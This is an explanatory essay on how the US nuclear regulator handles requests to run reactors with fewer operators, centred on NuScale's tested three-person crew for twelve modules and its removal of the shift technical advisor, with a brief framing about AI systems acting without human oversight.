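# When regulators let machines run without people on site, and what their decisions imply for AI acting without human oversight

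## Why minimum-staffing rules exist and how a regulator can waive them

Many dangerous machines may by law run only while a minimum number of qualified people are present. Minimum-staffing rules set that number, the licences those people must hold and often where they must be. Nuclear reactors have such rules, and trains, airliners, heavy trucks and medical software have rules with a similar purpose. As automation has taken over more of the work, companies have asked regulators to lower the minimum or drop it. A staffing exemption is a regulator's permission to depart from such a rule. The decisions on these requests show what evidence regulators require before a machine may run with fewer people, or none. They also bear on AI systems that act without a human in the loop, meaning a person whose action or approval the system needs before or while it acts.

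A company may ask for far fewer staff than the rules require. NuScale Power, an American reactor company, designed a plant in which up to twelve small reactors share one control room. US rules require a licensed operator at the controls of every fuelled reactor, which would mean up to twelve operators at this plant. NuScale asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to accept a minimum crew of three for the whole plant. Both figures appear in the NRC safety evaluation that NuScale (2021) published with its staffing plan. The rule was written for plants with one, two or three large reactors, and NuScale wants to sell its design, so neither figure alone is strong evidence of how many people the plant needs.

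### Fewer people, people elsewhere, or no person needed

Companies make three different requests, and evidence for one seldom carries over to another.

Reduced staffing means fewer people on site doing much the same work as before, so the main question is whether they can keep up in the worst conditions. NuScale's crew of three is an example.

Remote operation moves the operators off site. There may be as many of them as before, with the same licences, but they depend on a communications link and can't walk over to a stuck valve. NRC staff anticipated this in 2005. The NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* mentions controlling reactors from laptops and personal digital assistants, but cautions that security constraints may limit the idea.

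Autonomous operation means that the system can act without a person's input, though someone may still be watching.

One project can combine all of these. A reactor that adjusts its own power, with nobody on site and one engineer watching from another state, would need permission for each. If three people cope with a serious accident in a simulator trial, that is good evidence that a crew of three is enough in the control room, weak evidence that the same three people could do the job remotely, and no evidence that the reactor could run without a crew.

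### What the people on site do

Reactor operators start pumps, shut the reactor down and work through emergency procedures, but they spend far more of a shift watching the plant. Watching includes noticing when the automation has done something odd and taking over from it, and NRC reviewers look specifically at how a crew manages the switch between automatic and manual control. Automation can do much of both the acting and the watching. Protection systems, for example, can bring a plant to a safe shutdown with no operator action.

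Diagnosis is harder to hand over, because someone has to work out what is happening when no procedure covers the event. The five-member Commission that heads the NRC said in a 1989 policy statement that some people on each shift need "an innate understanding of the systems-level performance" of the plant, because situations will arise that training and procedures do not cover. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) still relies on that statement.

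People on site also make repairs. In 2005, NRC staff expected that operators freed from monitoring might take on most of a site's maintenance, so a company that later cuts those operators also cuts its repair crew. People also give each other a second opinion. US reactors have had a shift technical advisor for this purpose, an engineer who advises the crew during abnormal events and does not operate the controls.

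Finally, a person is accountable for the result. The newest US reactor rules let a plant break a condition of its licence in an emergency if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would be adequate. According to the NRC guidance, a senior operator or another person authorised by the rules must approve the step first. An applicant who proves that the automation can monitor and act still has to account for that decision, and for diagnosis and repair.

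### Three Mile Island and the rule of 1983

Before 1979, US rules required only that a nuclear plant have an operator at the controls while the reactor ran and a senior operator at the facility or on call. A senior operator's licence also allows them to direct other operators.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Licensed operators were in the control room throughout, but they misread their instruments and cut back the automatic emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. According to the safety evaluation in NuScale, the studies that followed concluded that crews had to become better at recognising, diagnosing and dealing with abnormal conditions. The NRC therefore asked for more and better-qualified people on shift.

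The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the licensed-operator staffing rule on 11 July 1983, and it took effect on 1 January 1984. *Task HF1*, the agency's record of the work, describes a survey of staffing at American and foreign utilities that covered plant size, control room arrangement and plant layout. The required staffing numbers are therefore based at least partly on what utilities were already doing.

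The rule is section 50.54(m) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 10 CFR 50.54(m). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses*, its requirements are conditions of every operating licence for a power reactor, so a plant that falls short of them is in breach of its licence. The core of the rule is a table of minimum numbers per shift, which the NRC guidance reproduces. These are its figures for a site where every reactor is running and for one where every reactor is in cold shutdown or refuelling:

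| Reactors on site | Control rooms | Minimum crew, all running | Minimum crew, none running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 senior operators, 2 operators | 1 senior operator, 1 operator |
| 2 | 1 | 2 senior operators, 3 operators | 1 senior operator, 2 operators |
| 2 | 2 | 3 senior operators, 4 operators | 1 senior operator, 2 operators |
| 3 | 2 | 3 senior operators, 5 operators | 1 senior operator, 3 operators |
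| 3 | 3 | 4 senior operators, 6 operators | 1 senior operator, 3 operators |

Further paragraphs specify where these people must be. A senior operator responsible for the whole plant must be on site whenever a reactor contains fuel. A senior operator must also be in the control room while a reactor runs, and an operator or senior operator must be at the controls of each fuelled reactor at all times. When workers move fuel or otherwise alter the core, a senior operator must supervise them directly and have no other duties. NRC staff later described the thinking behind the numbers as a margin-of-safety policy of having enough people to run the plant safely, "plus one more, in case something happens to one of them".

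The table stops at three reactors, with no more than two sharing a control room, so it does not cover NuScale's twelve-reactor plant. The requirement for someone at the controls of each fuelled reactor still applies, so twelve reactors need twelve people. That number follows from the wording of the requirement, not from any study of a twelve-reactor plant.

### The legal test for an exemption

The power to waive the rule comes from another section of the same title, 10 CFR 50.12, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific exemptions*. An exemption has to pass two tests. First, the law must permit it, it must not present an undue risk to public health and safety, and it must be consistent with the common defence and security. Second, the NRC will not even consider a request unless "special circumstances" are present, and the regulation lists six:

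1. The rule conflicts with another NRC rule or requirement.
2. Applying the rule would not serve its underlying purpose, or is not necessary to achieve it.
3. Compliance would bring hardship or cost far beyond what the NRC contemplated when it adopted the rule, or beyond what others in the same position bear.
4. The exemption would benefit public health and safety enough to make up for any decrease in safety.
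5. The relief is temporary and the applicant has tried in good faith to comply.
6. Some other material circumstance exists which the NRC did not consider when it adopted the rule, and an exemption would be in the public interest.

An applicant who relies on the sixth ground alone must wait until the NRC's executive director for operations has consulted the Commission.

The second ground best fits a staffing request. If the purpose of 50.54(m) is to have enough people on hand to deal with an accident, and a new design needs fewer people to do so, then the number the rule requires is not necessary. Cost can also count, under the third ground, but even a company facing ruinous staffing costs must show that the exemption presents no undue risk.

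This text sets the standard at "undue risk", and its fourth ground explicitly allows for some decrease in safety, so the plant need not be as safe with the exemption as without it. The staff guidance of 2005 sets a stricter equivalent-safety test, under which the reviewer must find that safety will stay at a level comparable to that under the rule. The wording of the test varies slightly, from a "comparable" level in the opening pages to "at least the same level of assurance" as the current regulations in the reviewer's last question. The guidance is one of the NRC's technical reports, called NUREGs, which are not legally binding, so the Commission could lawfully accept a looser standard.

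The comparison is also hard to make for a new design. Nobody has run a twelve-reactor NuScale plant with twelve operators, so the reviewer has to compare one hypothetical crew with another. For plants under Part 53, a newer set of reactor rules, NRC staff have dropped the comparison and instead ask whether the staffing plan gives reasonable assurance that the plant can maintain its safety functions.

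### What a plant can do by itself

Most applicants argue that their plant asks less of its crew, and they do so in a small technical vocabulary.

An inherent safety characteristic is a property of the material or design that limits harm by itself. In ordinary reactor fuel, for example, uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons as it heats up, which leaves fewer to split other atoms and slows the chain reaction. No part has to work for this to happen. The effect has limits because fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction has stopped. That leftover heat melted the core at Three Mile Island.

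A passive safety feature works by gravity, convection or stored energy, without external power or an operator, such as a water tank above the reactor that drains down into it. Passive equipment can still fail if a pipe clogs or a valve sticks, but it doesn't need a pump to keep running or a diesel generator to start. According to NRC guidance, passive features give operators longer to respond, and extra people can reach the plant in that time, so fewer need to be there at the start. This argument holds only as long as somebody can get there, so it does not by itself support having nobody to call.

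Applicants also have to say which accidents their claims cover. A design-basis event is an accident or fault that the plant must be designed to withstand, such as the break of a large cooling pipe. Rarer and more severe events are called beyond-design-basis events. A credited operator action is a human action that the safety analysis relies on to prevent or limit an accident, such as opening a particular valve within half an hour. A design with no credited operator actions can, according to its safety analysis, withstand its design-basis events without any action by the crew.

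Much of the disagreement over staffing exemptions is about whether the crew adds to defence in depth, the principle of having several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to harm. In a reactor, the layers include the metal casing of the fuel, the steel vessel and the containment building. Supporters of an exemption can argue that people who have no role in any analysed accident add little protection and some risk of error. Opponents can answer that the analysis covers only the accidents analysts thought of, and that people are the one layer able to improvise. Three Mile Island gives some support to both sides, since the crew made the accident worse but could have stopped it if they had understood what was happening. Counting the crew actions that the safety analysis relies on cannot settle the disagreement, because the count leaves out whatever the analysts failed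 to imagine.

### How NRC staff review a request

The NRC's 2005 guidance, NUREG-1791, gives an eleven-step method for reviewing exemption requests. The NRC wrote it before anyone knew what those requests would look like.

The reviewer first determines what the applicant is asking for. Terms such as "operator", "control room" and "at the controls" can have different meanings in a new design, so the applicant has to redefine them. If the applicant has not identified every exemption the plan needs from other rules, the review stops until the request is complete.

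The concept of operations comes next. It describes how many people monitor and control the plant on each shift, what the automation does, and who may override it.

The applicant then chooses which operational conditions to analyse, with emphasis on those hardest for people: failed instruments and displays, accidents, beyond-design-basis events that matter to the overall risk, systems that interfere with one another, and fatigue. The applicant may leave conditions out but must give reasons. This choice matters because a small crew will look adequate if all the scenarios are easy. The reviewer also wants the applicant to search operating experience for past staffing problems, if necessary in other industries such as chemical manufacturing.

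Function analysis lists what has to happen to keep the plant safe, and function allocation assigns each item to people, automation or both. For any human action that matters to the risk, the applicant must set out the consequences of omitting it, doing it incompletely or doing it late. Task analysis then breaks the human share into tasks and compares the time available for each with the time it takes, preferably as a statistical distribution rather than a single figure. If a fault leaves eight minutes for two tasks that take six minutes each, for example, the plant needs at least two people, who can finish in time if they are already in the room and nothing else goes wrong.

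The tasks are combined into jobs, and the reviewer looks for jobs that conflict. The standard example is a senior operator who must monitor the whole plant but also has to work controls or answer questions from outside the control room. The staffing plan is based on the jobs and sets how many people must be qualified and available for each. It includes shift schedules and, if the plan relies on people coming from home, their travel times. The reviewer may also ask for more data, such as an analysis of how likely human errors are.

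The steps so far are done on paper. Validation, which the guidance calls the most important step, tests whether the proposed crew can do the work while the plant, its systems and the people affect one another. The evidence may come from three sources. Operating experience is convincing when the plants are similar, but a new design has little of it. Simulator trials with real people can cover rare accidents, though simulators are often busy with training and few people may yet be qualified to run the new plant. Computer models of human performance make it easy to compare crews of different sizes, but they often rest on limited data, which leaves them open to challenge.

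The applicant has to state the criteria for passing the trial. The guidance gives examples: nobody takes more than 10 percent longer than the nominal time for a task, a given task begins within 60 seconds of a given event, and the crew omits no action. Workload must be neither excessive nor minimal, and the crew must maintain situation awareness, meaning an accurate understanding of what has happened, the plant's current state and what will happen next. A trial of this sort is strong evidence about the scenarios it includes, but for other accidents it provides only the hope that a crew with spare capacity will cope.

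The final decision rests on the combined findings of all the steps. If the evidence falls short, the reviewer lists the analyses, data or changes to the request that are still needed.

For some years no one used this method. In papers from 1993 and 2002, NRC staff had questioned whether one control room should run more than two reactors, or run them with fewer people than the rule required, though they acknowledged that the right number might depend on the design. The agency prepared for small and multi-unit plants in SECY-11-0098, a staff paper to the Commission dated 22 July 2011 on operator staffing at such plants. The NuScale evaluation cites this paper as the precedent for the company's approach of justifying a crew by testing it under demanding, high-workload conditions.

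### Why the applicant has to prove the case

Under the guidance, the applicant must submit evidence that its staffing proposal is adequate for safe operation under all relevant conditions, and the NRC does not have to show that three operators are too few.

There are decent reasons beyond the wording to put the burden of proof on the applicant. The applicant has the design data, the simulator and the people who know how the plant behaves. A staffing rule has been through a public process and binds everyone, whereas an exemption helps one company. Wrongly approving an exemption is also much worse than wrongly refusing one, because a wrong refusal makes the company pay for operators it does not need, while the NRC may not discover a wrong approval until there is an accident.

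The argument against this burden is that it protects a number that may have no bearing on the plant in question. The NRC now says that the 1983 figures, drawn up for large water-cooled reactors, could require too many or too few operators at a plant of another design. Requiring too few is the more worrying error because the exemption process will not reveal it. A company will apply for an exemption and prove its case if its minimum is too high, but it has no reason to apply if its minimum is too low.

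Exemptions are also slow, because each applicant has to argue the same point from scratch. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* quotes Mike Franovich, incoming director of the NRC's research office, calling regulation by exemption "inherently inefficient". He was discussing the NRC's proposed overhaul of its reactor rules, a package of 17 measures that Power Magazine dates to 1 July 2026. New rules can remove the need for a waiver and still leave the burden of proof on the company. Part 53 sets no fixed minimum crew, so an applicant proposes its own and doesn't need an exemption, but it must still supply the analyses and validation that show the crew is large enough.

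## NuScale: testing whether three operators can run twelve reactors

NuScale has twice asked the NRC to accept a small crew. In September 2015 it proposed that six licensed operators run up to twelve reactors from one control room. After crews of six passed a simulator test, the company reduced the crew to three and tested again. Most of the record is public, so outsiders can check what NuScale had to prove and how much of the proof came from the tests.

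### Six operators, then three

The crew of six consisted of three operators and three senior operators, which did not fit the 1983 staffing rule. In January 2016, NRC staff offered NuScale two ways to resolve the conflict. NuScale chose to propose its own staffing rule as part of its design certification, a regulation in which the NRC approves the safety of a standard design so that each buyer does not have to prove it again. The NRC (2023) included the six-person crew in the final certification rule, published that January. A company that builds the certified plant with six operators therefore needs no exemption.

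The evidence for six operators came from a simulator test in August 2016, in which two crews each ran three scenarios. In one, several safety systems failed and the operators had to add water to prevent core damage. Another disrupted several modules at once. A module is NuScale's name for one reactor with its steam generators and steel containment. The third was a large-scale failure of the automation. NuScale's control engineers did not think this was credible, but it covered many smaller failures. Both crews met all the criteria.

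NuScale ran its second test in May 2019 with crews of three and submitted a new staffing plan in June 2020. NRC staff audited it that August, sent fifteen questions in October and approved the plan on 26 May 2021. The plan set the minimum crew at one operator and two senior operators and removed the shift technical advisor.

The NRC thus accepted three operators before its rule for six took effect. The six-person crew is part of a regulation, whereas the 2021 approval is a finding that a future plant owner may cite as the technical basis for an exemption request. The approval does not itself exempt any plant, and an owner using the certified design would need an exemption from that design's own six-person rule. NuScale could not request the exemption itself because the staffing requirements apply to licence holders and NuScale only designs the plant.

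The approved plan requires only two of the three people to be in the control room, one a senior operator and the other at the controls. The third may be anywhere on site, so two people may at times be watching twelve reactors. If someone is unexpectedly absent, the crew may fall below three for up to two hours while the plant finds a replacement.

### What the design leaves for the crew to do

Each module in the certified design produces 50 megawatts of electricity. Water circulates through the core by natural convection, and the modules sit partly submerged in a shared underground pool that absorbs their heat. According to the NRC, the plant needs no emergency diesel generators and no pumps to inject water into the core after an accident.

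NuScale's safety analysis does not rely on operators to act in any design-basis event. *Human Factors Engineering*, the NRC staff's review of the first design, cites NuScale's application for the further claim that operators need do nothing for 72 hours after such an event. In principle, then, a NuScale crew could leave the plant alone in the first minutes after a fault, which is when the crew at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling.

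The risk analysis found two important human actions, meaning operator actions that matter to the outcome, for accidents beyond the design basis, when several safety systems fail together. One action adds water to the reactor vessel, and the other adds it to the containment around the vessel. A single person can do either from the control room.

The published documents give several figures for how long that person has. The original risk analysis allowed 90 minutes. NuScale (2020), the company's answers to the NRC's questions, uses 56 minutes for the water injection that it timed. The NRC review puts the tightest limits at about 30 minutes. NRC staff asked about inconsistencies, but NuScale's explanation is proprietary. The discrepancy probably doesn't change the result, because crews of three took 10 and 15 minutes when they rehearsed the injection, so the slower crew would have used half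 of a 30-minute limit.

More seriously, the claim that the plant needs no operator action rested on an analysis with a known gap. When the NRC certified the design in January 2023, it left open whether the steam generator tubes could withstand oscillating water flow. Damage to several tubes could disrupt the natural circulation and interfere with the systems that cool the core, and NuScale's accident analyses did not cover multiple tube failures from this cause. Any company that wants to build the certified plant has to resolve the issue first.

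### How NuScale made the second test hard

NuScale wrote new scenarios for the crews of three because the 2016 ones had circulated inside the company and it could not rule out that someone had read them. It used a computer randomiser to pick a first set of events from its list of high-workload tasks, then built three scenarios around them. It aimed for the three together to include 70 percent of the conditions that NRC guidance lists for such tests, and it also added automation failures.

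The details are proprietary, but the NRC evaluation that NuScale published with its plan outlines the scenarios. In the first, coolant leaked from a module and the crew had to inject more. The simulator then showed core damage whatever the crew did, which was meant to put them under stress. The second took an accident with severe consequences for one module from the risk analysis of low-power and shutdown conditions, and added a problem on another module. In the third, a single event affected every module and the crew had to shut them all down by hand. They had many steps to carry out but no time pressure.

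All three scenarios went beyond the design basis. NRC staff reasoned that a crew able to handle them could also handle events that required fewer actions and caused less stress. That seems right for workload, provided the scenarios are among the hardest.

NuScale's draft plan stated that the workload in the scenarios "bounds" the workload expected at the plant, which would mean that operators would never face a heavier workload. After NRC staff asked for an explanation, NuScale instead described the workload as "representative of the highest-workload conditions the operators might face". This is a much weaker claim, and the change was sensible because no three scenarios could have supported the original.

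### Who took the test

NuScale drew the six people for its two crews from the participants in an earlier full test of the control room, who already had 260 hours of classroom teaching and 120 hours in the simulator. Training new people would have taken up to five more months. NRC guidance warns against choosing test participants for good performance, so the staff asked how NuScale had picked them.

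NuScale replied that it chose participants by availability and location. It took three of its own employees first, then two outsiders who lived nearby, and picked the last person partly to vary the ages and skills. The group included people from commercial plants and the nuclear navy, and the company also mentions recruits who had never operated a reactor. NuScale did not consider how well anyone had done in the earlier test, and NRC staff who watched the recordings saw that performance varied.

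Half of the participants therefore worked for NuScale, whose plan was being tested. The company said that none of the three had seen the scenarios or worked on the test, and I know of no sign that anyone cheated.

 Still, employees who know the design well and want it to succeed are not a typical crew.

Before the test, the participants had four hours of refresher teaching and 30 hours of simulator practice. NRC staff compared the practice with the test and found that 3 of the 20 test events had come up in training. The refresher also listed the operator actions that have time limits. Real operators would know those limits too, so the list gave the crews little unfair advantage.

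### The results

The crews completed every task in all three scenarios except one, and they met every time limit with room to spare. The exception, in the third scenario, was an administrative task with no time limit. Both crews put it aside to deal with a problem on one of the modules, and one crew never finished it. NRC staff thought this reasonable, since the task mattered less than the module.

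NuScale measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate the demands of their own work from 0 to 100. These are the averages by position:

| Position | Average | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator 1 | 21 | 15 | 28 |
| Reactor operator 2 | 13 | 10 | 15 |
| Control room supervisor | 18 | 11 | 25 |

The highest single score was 80, for frustration, from a supervisor in the scenario where the core was bound to be damaged. Both supervisors called the situation very stressful, but the two reactor operators reported fairly low workload in it.

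Participants also answered questions about the state of the plant at set points, to measure their situation awareness. They scored between 90 and 100 percent, averaging 97. The high average is reassuring, but it depends on how hard the questions were. NRC staff reviewing the first design had said that the pattern of answers is more informative than the score, since a question that everyone gets wrong may point to a bad display. NuScale found no pattern by person or position.

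Workload scores averaged only 10 to 28 in scenarios designed to overload people, which raises the opposite worry that the crew will have too little to do on an ordinary shift. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* for a later NuScale design says that operators with too little work may turn to paperwork and be slow to notice a change in the plant. NRC staff accepted the risk because one operator's main job is to monitor the plant, alarms announce changes, and no accident requires quick action. Their reasoning is sound, but it relies on the plant's design, because a test of high workload cannot show how alert three people remain after uneventful months.

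The most useful comparison came from a rehearsal. Before the formal test, the crews of three ran the 2016 scenarios that crews of six had already run. NuScale reports these times for the water injection, against the 56 minutes allowed:

| Crew | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Six people, first crew (2016) | 12 minutes |
| Six people, second crew (2016) | 14 minutes |
| Three people, first crew (2019) | 10 minutes |
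| Three people, second crew (2019) | 15 minutes |

Average situation awareness was 93 percent for both the larger crews and those half their size, as one would expect if the job needs only one person. The rehearsal had looser controls than the formal test. NuScale had kept the old scenarios on a company drive where employees could have found them, and only the test lead observed the crews. NRC staff thought it unlikely that anyone had looked at them, and counted the rehearsal as additional support.

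### The operator who might be elsewhere

NRC staff noticed in the video recordings that all three operators were in the control room at the start of every scenario. Since the plan lets one of them be anywhere on site, the staff asked whether starting with all three present affected the results.

NuScale answered that it did not. With an operator missing, the start of the scenario would mainly have tested calling somebody back, and other parts of the test already covered communication with people outside. The two remaining operators could begin to stabilise the plant at once. If they were busy, some of the emergency paperwork and notifications could wait for the third operator.

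The staff agreed. Design-basis events need no operator action, and one person can perform either of the two important actions, so two people are enough to start with. NuScale did not have to run the test again.

This conclusion is probably right, but the test did not establish it. NuScale never tested the plan at its lowest staffing, with two people responding to an accident on several modules. The NRC accepted that arrangement because of what the plant can do by itself.

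The recordings also showed supervisors spending much of their time on the telephone while the operators worked through procedures. The staff asked NuScale to state in the plan what outside help it assumed and how quickly it expected the third operator to return. NuScale added an unlicensed communicator to handle calls to outside agencies in an emergency. It also added assumptions to the plan, but they do not include a return time.

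### What six trials can prove

Two crews ran three scenarios each, which makes six trials. Suppose that a crew of three fails such a scenario with probability p. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For six trials the bound is about 39 percent, which means a crew with that failure rate would still have a 5 percent chance of getting through all six without a failure. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

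| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The 39 percent bound is too low because the trials were not fully independent. Each three-person crew ran all three scenarios, and a strong crew would tend to pass them all. If only the two crews count as independent, the bound rises to 78 percent. The bound also depends on what counts as a failure. One of the NRC's example test criteria is that the crew omits no action. By that standard, the unfinished administrative task makes one failure in six, for a bound of about 58 percent. Adding the six rehearsal runs to the six clean trials would lower the bound to 22 percent, but only if all twelve were independent.

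The scenarios were deliberately hard, which favours NuScale because crews should fail less often in milder events. A count of passes also leaves out the timings, and a crew that needs 15 of its 56 minutes gives stronger evidence of reliability than one that barely passes. But six trials cannot show that a crew of three is highly reliable. A company would need about 300 trials without a failure to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 percent.

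How much this matters depends on how often the plant needs its crew to prevent an accident. If a crew really fails 39 percent of the time, a hypothetical plant that needs it once every ten years would have an accident about every 25 years, which would be alarming. At a plant that needs the crew once every 100,000 years, the same failure rate would mean an accident about every 250,000 years, which would be tolerable.

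NuScale argues that its plant will hardly ever depend on its operators, and most of the assurance comes from the analysis behind that claim. The six trials show that three people can do the job without being overwhelmed, but they provide little assurance if the analysis is wrong.

### The conditions on the approval

The NRC therefore tied its approval to the design. A condition of applicability is a stated fact about the design or crew that must stay true for the approval to remain usable. A plant owner who wants to rely on the NuScale plan has to show that:

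- the safety analysis credits no operator action in design-basis events;
- there are two important human actions, which are easy to recognise and which one licensed operator can complete from the control room;
- the control room keeps certain features, including displays of the main safety functions with links to the right procedures, ranked alarms, and a display of trends across all the modules;
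- operator training covers the relevant science and engineering, the particular plant, and how to limit core damage.

The owner must also evaluate any departure from the staffing assumptions in the test. The plant relies on many people besides the three operators who run the twelve reactors. Separate staff handle refuelling, which is not directed from the control room. A separate work control centre helps at busy times, and other people serve as the fire brigade and the emergency medical team.

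The tests of the control room crew did not cover refuelling, including the crane work of moving modules. According to the NRC review of the first design, dropped modules were the largest contributor to the risk of core damage during low-power and shutdown operation, and errors by crane operators could contribute. The plan does keep the existing requirement that a dedicated senior operator supervise any movement of fuel.

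NRC staff asked why the list did not include the plant's high level of automation, which should reduce the operators' work. NuScale replied that the automation mainly helps operators produce electricity efficiently and, "much like the operators", has no substantial effect on safety. NuScale was asking for a smaller crew on the grounds that neither the crew nor the software that assists it does much to keep the plant safe.

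The conditions also set no minimum time for the two important actions, so a redesigned plant that allowed five minutes instead of 56 could still meet their wording. NuScale argued that extra operators would not help with a task that one person can do, however long that person has. This holds if the person is free and notices the need, but with only five minutes, it might be worth having a second person watching.

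If a plant does not meet the conditions, the owner must do further evaluations to show that it does not need more operators. Approval for one design does not automatically cover the company's other designs.

### A more powerful module

The simulator in the 2019 test modelled 50-megawatt modules, but by August 2020 NuScale was planning 60-megawatt modules, and it later raised the figure to 77. NRC staff worried that more power might change the accident analyses and reveal new actions that operators would have to take. They approved the plan without knowing what effect the extra power would have, and relied on the first two conditions to catch any such change.

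The later design has up to six modules instead of twelve. NuScale again proposed three operators, and the NRC staff, reviewing the October 2023 application, accepted the earlier tests as evidence. They reasoned that a crew that had coped with twelve modules would have less work with six. They also found that the new design had no important human actions, because design changes had made the original two less significant to risk.

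Fewer modules should mean less work, but that is not enough by itself, because each module is about 50 percent more powerful and the crews had trained and been tested on the less powerful version. A stronger reason is that the operators still have nothing essential to do under the revised analysis, so here too the NRC was relying mainly on the design.

A future owner can use the finding as a technical basis for requesting an exemption for three operators, but must still make the request. Because the control room design was unfinished, the NRC also requires a new full test of it before the plant may load fuel. The test allows crews to fail a scenario at first if NuScale or the owner corrects the problem and the scenario then meets its criteria. If the results show that three operators are too few, the crew can still be enlarged before the plant starts.

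## Removing the engineer who gives a second opinion

NuScale's crew of three also had no shift technical advisor, the engineer who advises a US reactor crew when something goes wrong. When the NRC accepted this in 2021, every operating power reactor in the country had an advisor on shift. Part of an advisor's job is to notice when the crew has misunderstood the plant, and the simulator test provides little evidence of how well a crew would do that without one.

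### A stopgap that lasted forty years

The NRC created the post after Three Mile Island. In October 1979 it told every operating plant to have an advisor on duty by 1 January 1980, and later made this binding through orders to individual plants. The advisor needed a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, plus training in accident analysis and in how the plant responds to abnormal events. NRC guidance gave the advisor "no duties or responsibilities for manipulation of controls or command of operations", which left the advisor free to watch, check and advise the shift supervisor.

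The history comes from *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (Doane, 2021; SECY-21-0039). Doane, then the NRC's executive director for operations, wrote the paper to explain to the Commission why the staff would let NuScale drop the post.

The NRC meant the advisor to be temporary. In November 1980 it wrote that the need for one might end once plants had upgraded the qualifications of their shift supervisors and senior operators and had "acceptably upgraded" the control room's displays and controls. It never specified how much better either had to be, so no plant could show that it had done enough, even though both improved. Senior operators had to have more experience, crews trained more on simulators, the pass mark in the written examination went up, and the NRC required control rooms to have a console showing the plant's safety status.

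In 1985 the Commission let plants combine the advisor's job with that of one of the senior operators already required on shift, and said it preferred this. Whoever held both jobs still needed a technical degree or a Professional Engineer's licence, but now helped to run the plant. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1982), a group of experts that advises the Commission independently of the NRC staff, had strongly endorsed combining the jobs. One member, Jesse Ebersole, dissented in 1984, arguing that a third party with a different perspective would have prevented some accidents.

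In 1989 the Commission considered requiring every senior operator to hold a degree. It chose to encourage degrees instead, and said it supported keeping the advisor as an "independent engineering and accident assessment capability". That statement is hard to reconcile with its preference for a merged post. The policy guaranteed that someone on shift had an engineering or science background, but a plant could comply without an independent observer.

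### How NRC staff justified the removal

NuScale argued that it had met both of the 1980 conditions. NRC staff agreed that operator training had improved a great deal but did not think this alone justified removing the advisor. They relied on a combination of reasons, most of them specific to NuScale's design.

One was automatic monitoring of the critical safety functions, which must keep working to protect the core and contain radioactivity. In an emergency at an ordinary plant, the advisor checks each function by reading several separate instruments. NuScale's control system checks them continuously, displays the results so the crew can read them at a glance, and links any function in trouble to the steps for restoring it. Staff who watched the simulator tests saw crews assess the functions well within the time limit. The system also prompts the crew to consider whether they must declare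 an emergency.

The emergency procedures are symptom-based, so operators respond to what the instruments show without first having to work out the cause. If water is low, for example, the procedure can be to add water whether or not they know where the leak is. The control system helps select the procedure, another task that advisors have traditionally helped with.

NuScale then had to find new owners for the advisor's work. Its original analysis gave the advisor 32 tasks. According to NuScale, a closer look added five by splitting up existing tasks and deleted ten that were duplicates or no longer necessary. It dealt with the remaining 27 as follows:

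| Type of task | Number | What NuScale did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the plant and crew | 17 | Left to the control room supervisor, who already had the same tasks |
| Emergency plan | 8 | Gave to the shift manager, with help from the emergency organisation |
| Non-emergency notifications | 2 | Gave to the shift manager, who can delay them |

NuScale concluded that the reassignment would hardly change the supervisor's workload, since the supervisor was already responsible for all seventeen oversight tasks. That is correct, but a second check always duplicates somebody's work. When an advisor and a supervisor both evaluate the state of the plant, the value comes from having two people do it. Under NuScale's reassignment, someone is still responsible for every task, but one of the two opinions is lost.

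NRC staff also relied on the plant's limited need for operators. In 1985 the Commission defined accident assessment as "immediate actions needed to be taken while an event is in progress". Since no analysed event at a NuScale plant requires immediate action by the operators, the staff found that the policy on accident assessment did not apply. However, they acknowledged that the advisor was also a layer of defence in depth, which matters most in events the analysis missed.

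Finally, the staff asked whether at least one person on shift should have a technical degree. NuScale replied that it would make no difference, and the staff agreed that nobody needed one. Operators would learn the relevant mathematics, physics and thermodynamics in training, the displays were easy to understand, and the analysed accidents left plenty of time. If their training and procedures didn't cover a situation, operators could call the plant's engineers or the emergency organisation.

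Doane's paper informed the Commission of all this and did not ask for a vote. The Commission raised no objection.

### Whether a second senior operator is independent

The staff expected the second senior operator to give the second opinion in the engineer's place. That operator has the same training as the supervisor in the emergency plan and the plant's operating limits, and had time to help in the test recordings.

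The second senior operator also fills one of the two reactor operator positions, working the controls under the supervisor's direction. The NRC had barred the original advisor from doing this. The second senior operator could also be the crew member who is elsewhere on site, leaving the supervisor with only a reactor operator in the room to consult.

The main objection came from Dennis Bley, a member of the advisory committee. In *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, he accepted that a second senior operator dealt with workload and education, but said this did not address groupthink, the tendency of a close group to stop looking for evidence against its shared view. Bley had served in the nuclear navy and read many of its incident reports. He wrote that senior officers who watched without taking part often gave the hint that ended an escalating event, but that when they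 took over, "things often fell apart".

In an experiment at the Halden project's control room simulator in Norway, five crews of licensed operators worked through six complex scenarios with the advisor next to the shift supervisor, at a separate desk in the same room, or in another room. In all three positions, the advisor had plant data and could see and hear the crew. Kaarstad, Mc Donald and Odéen (2024) report in *An Explorative Study of Nuclear Operators' Perception of Groupthink* that expert observers thought advisors did the independent part of the job better from the other room. Groupthink occurred in all three arrangements, but less often in that one. Bley describes the experiment as finding no groupthink when the advisor was in a separate room, which overstates the benefit of distance.

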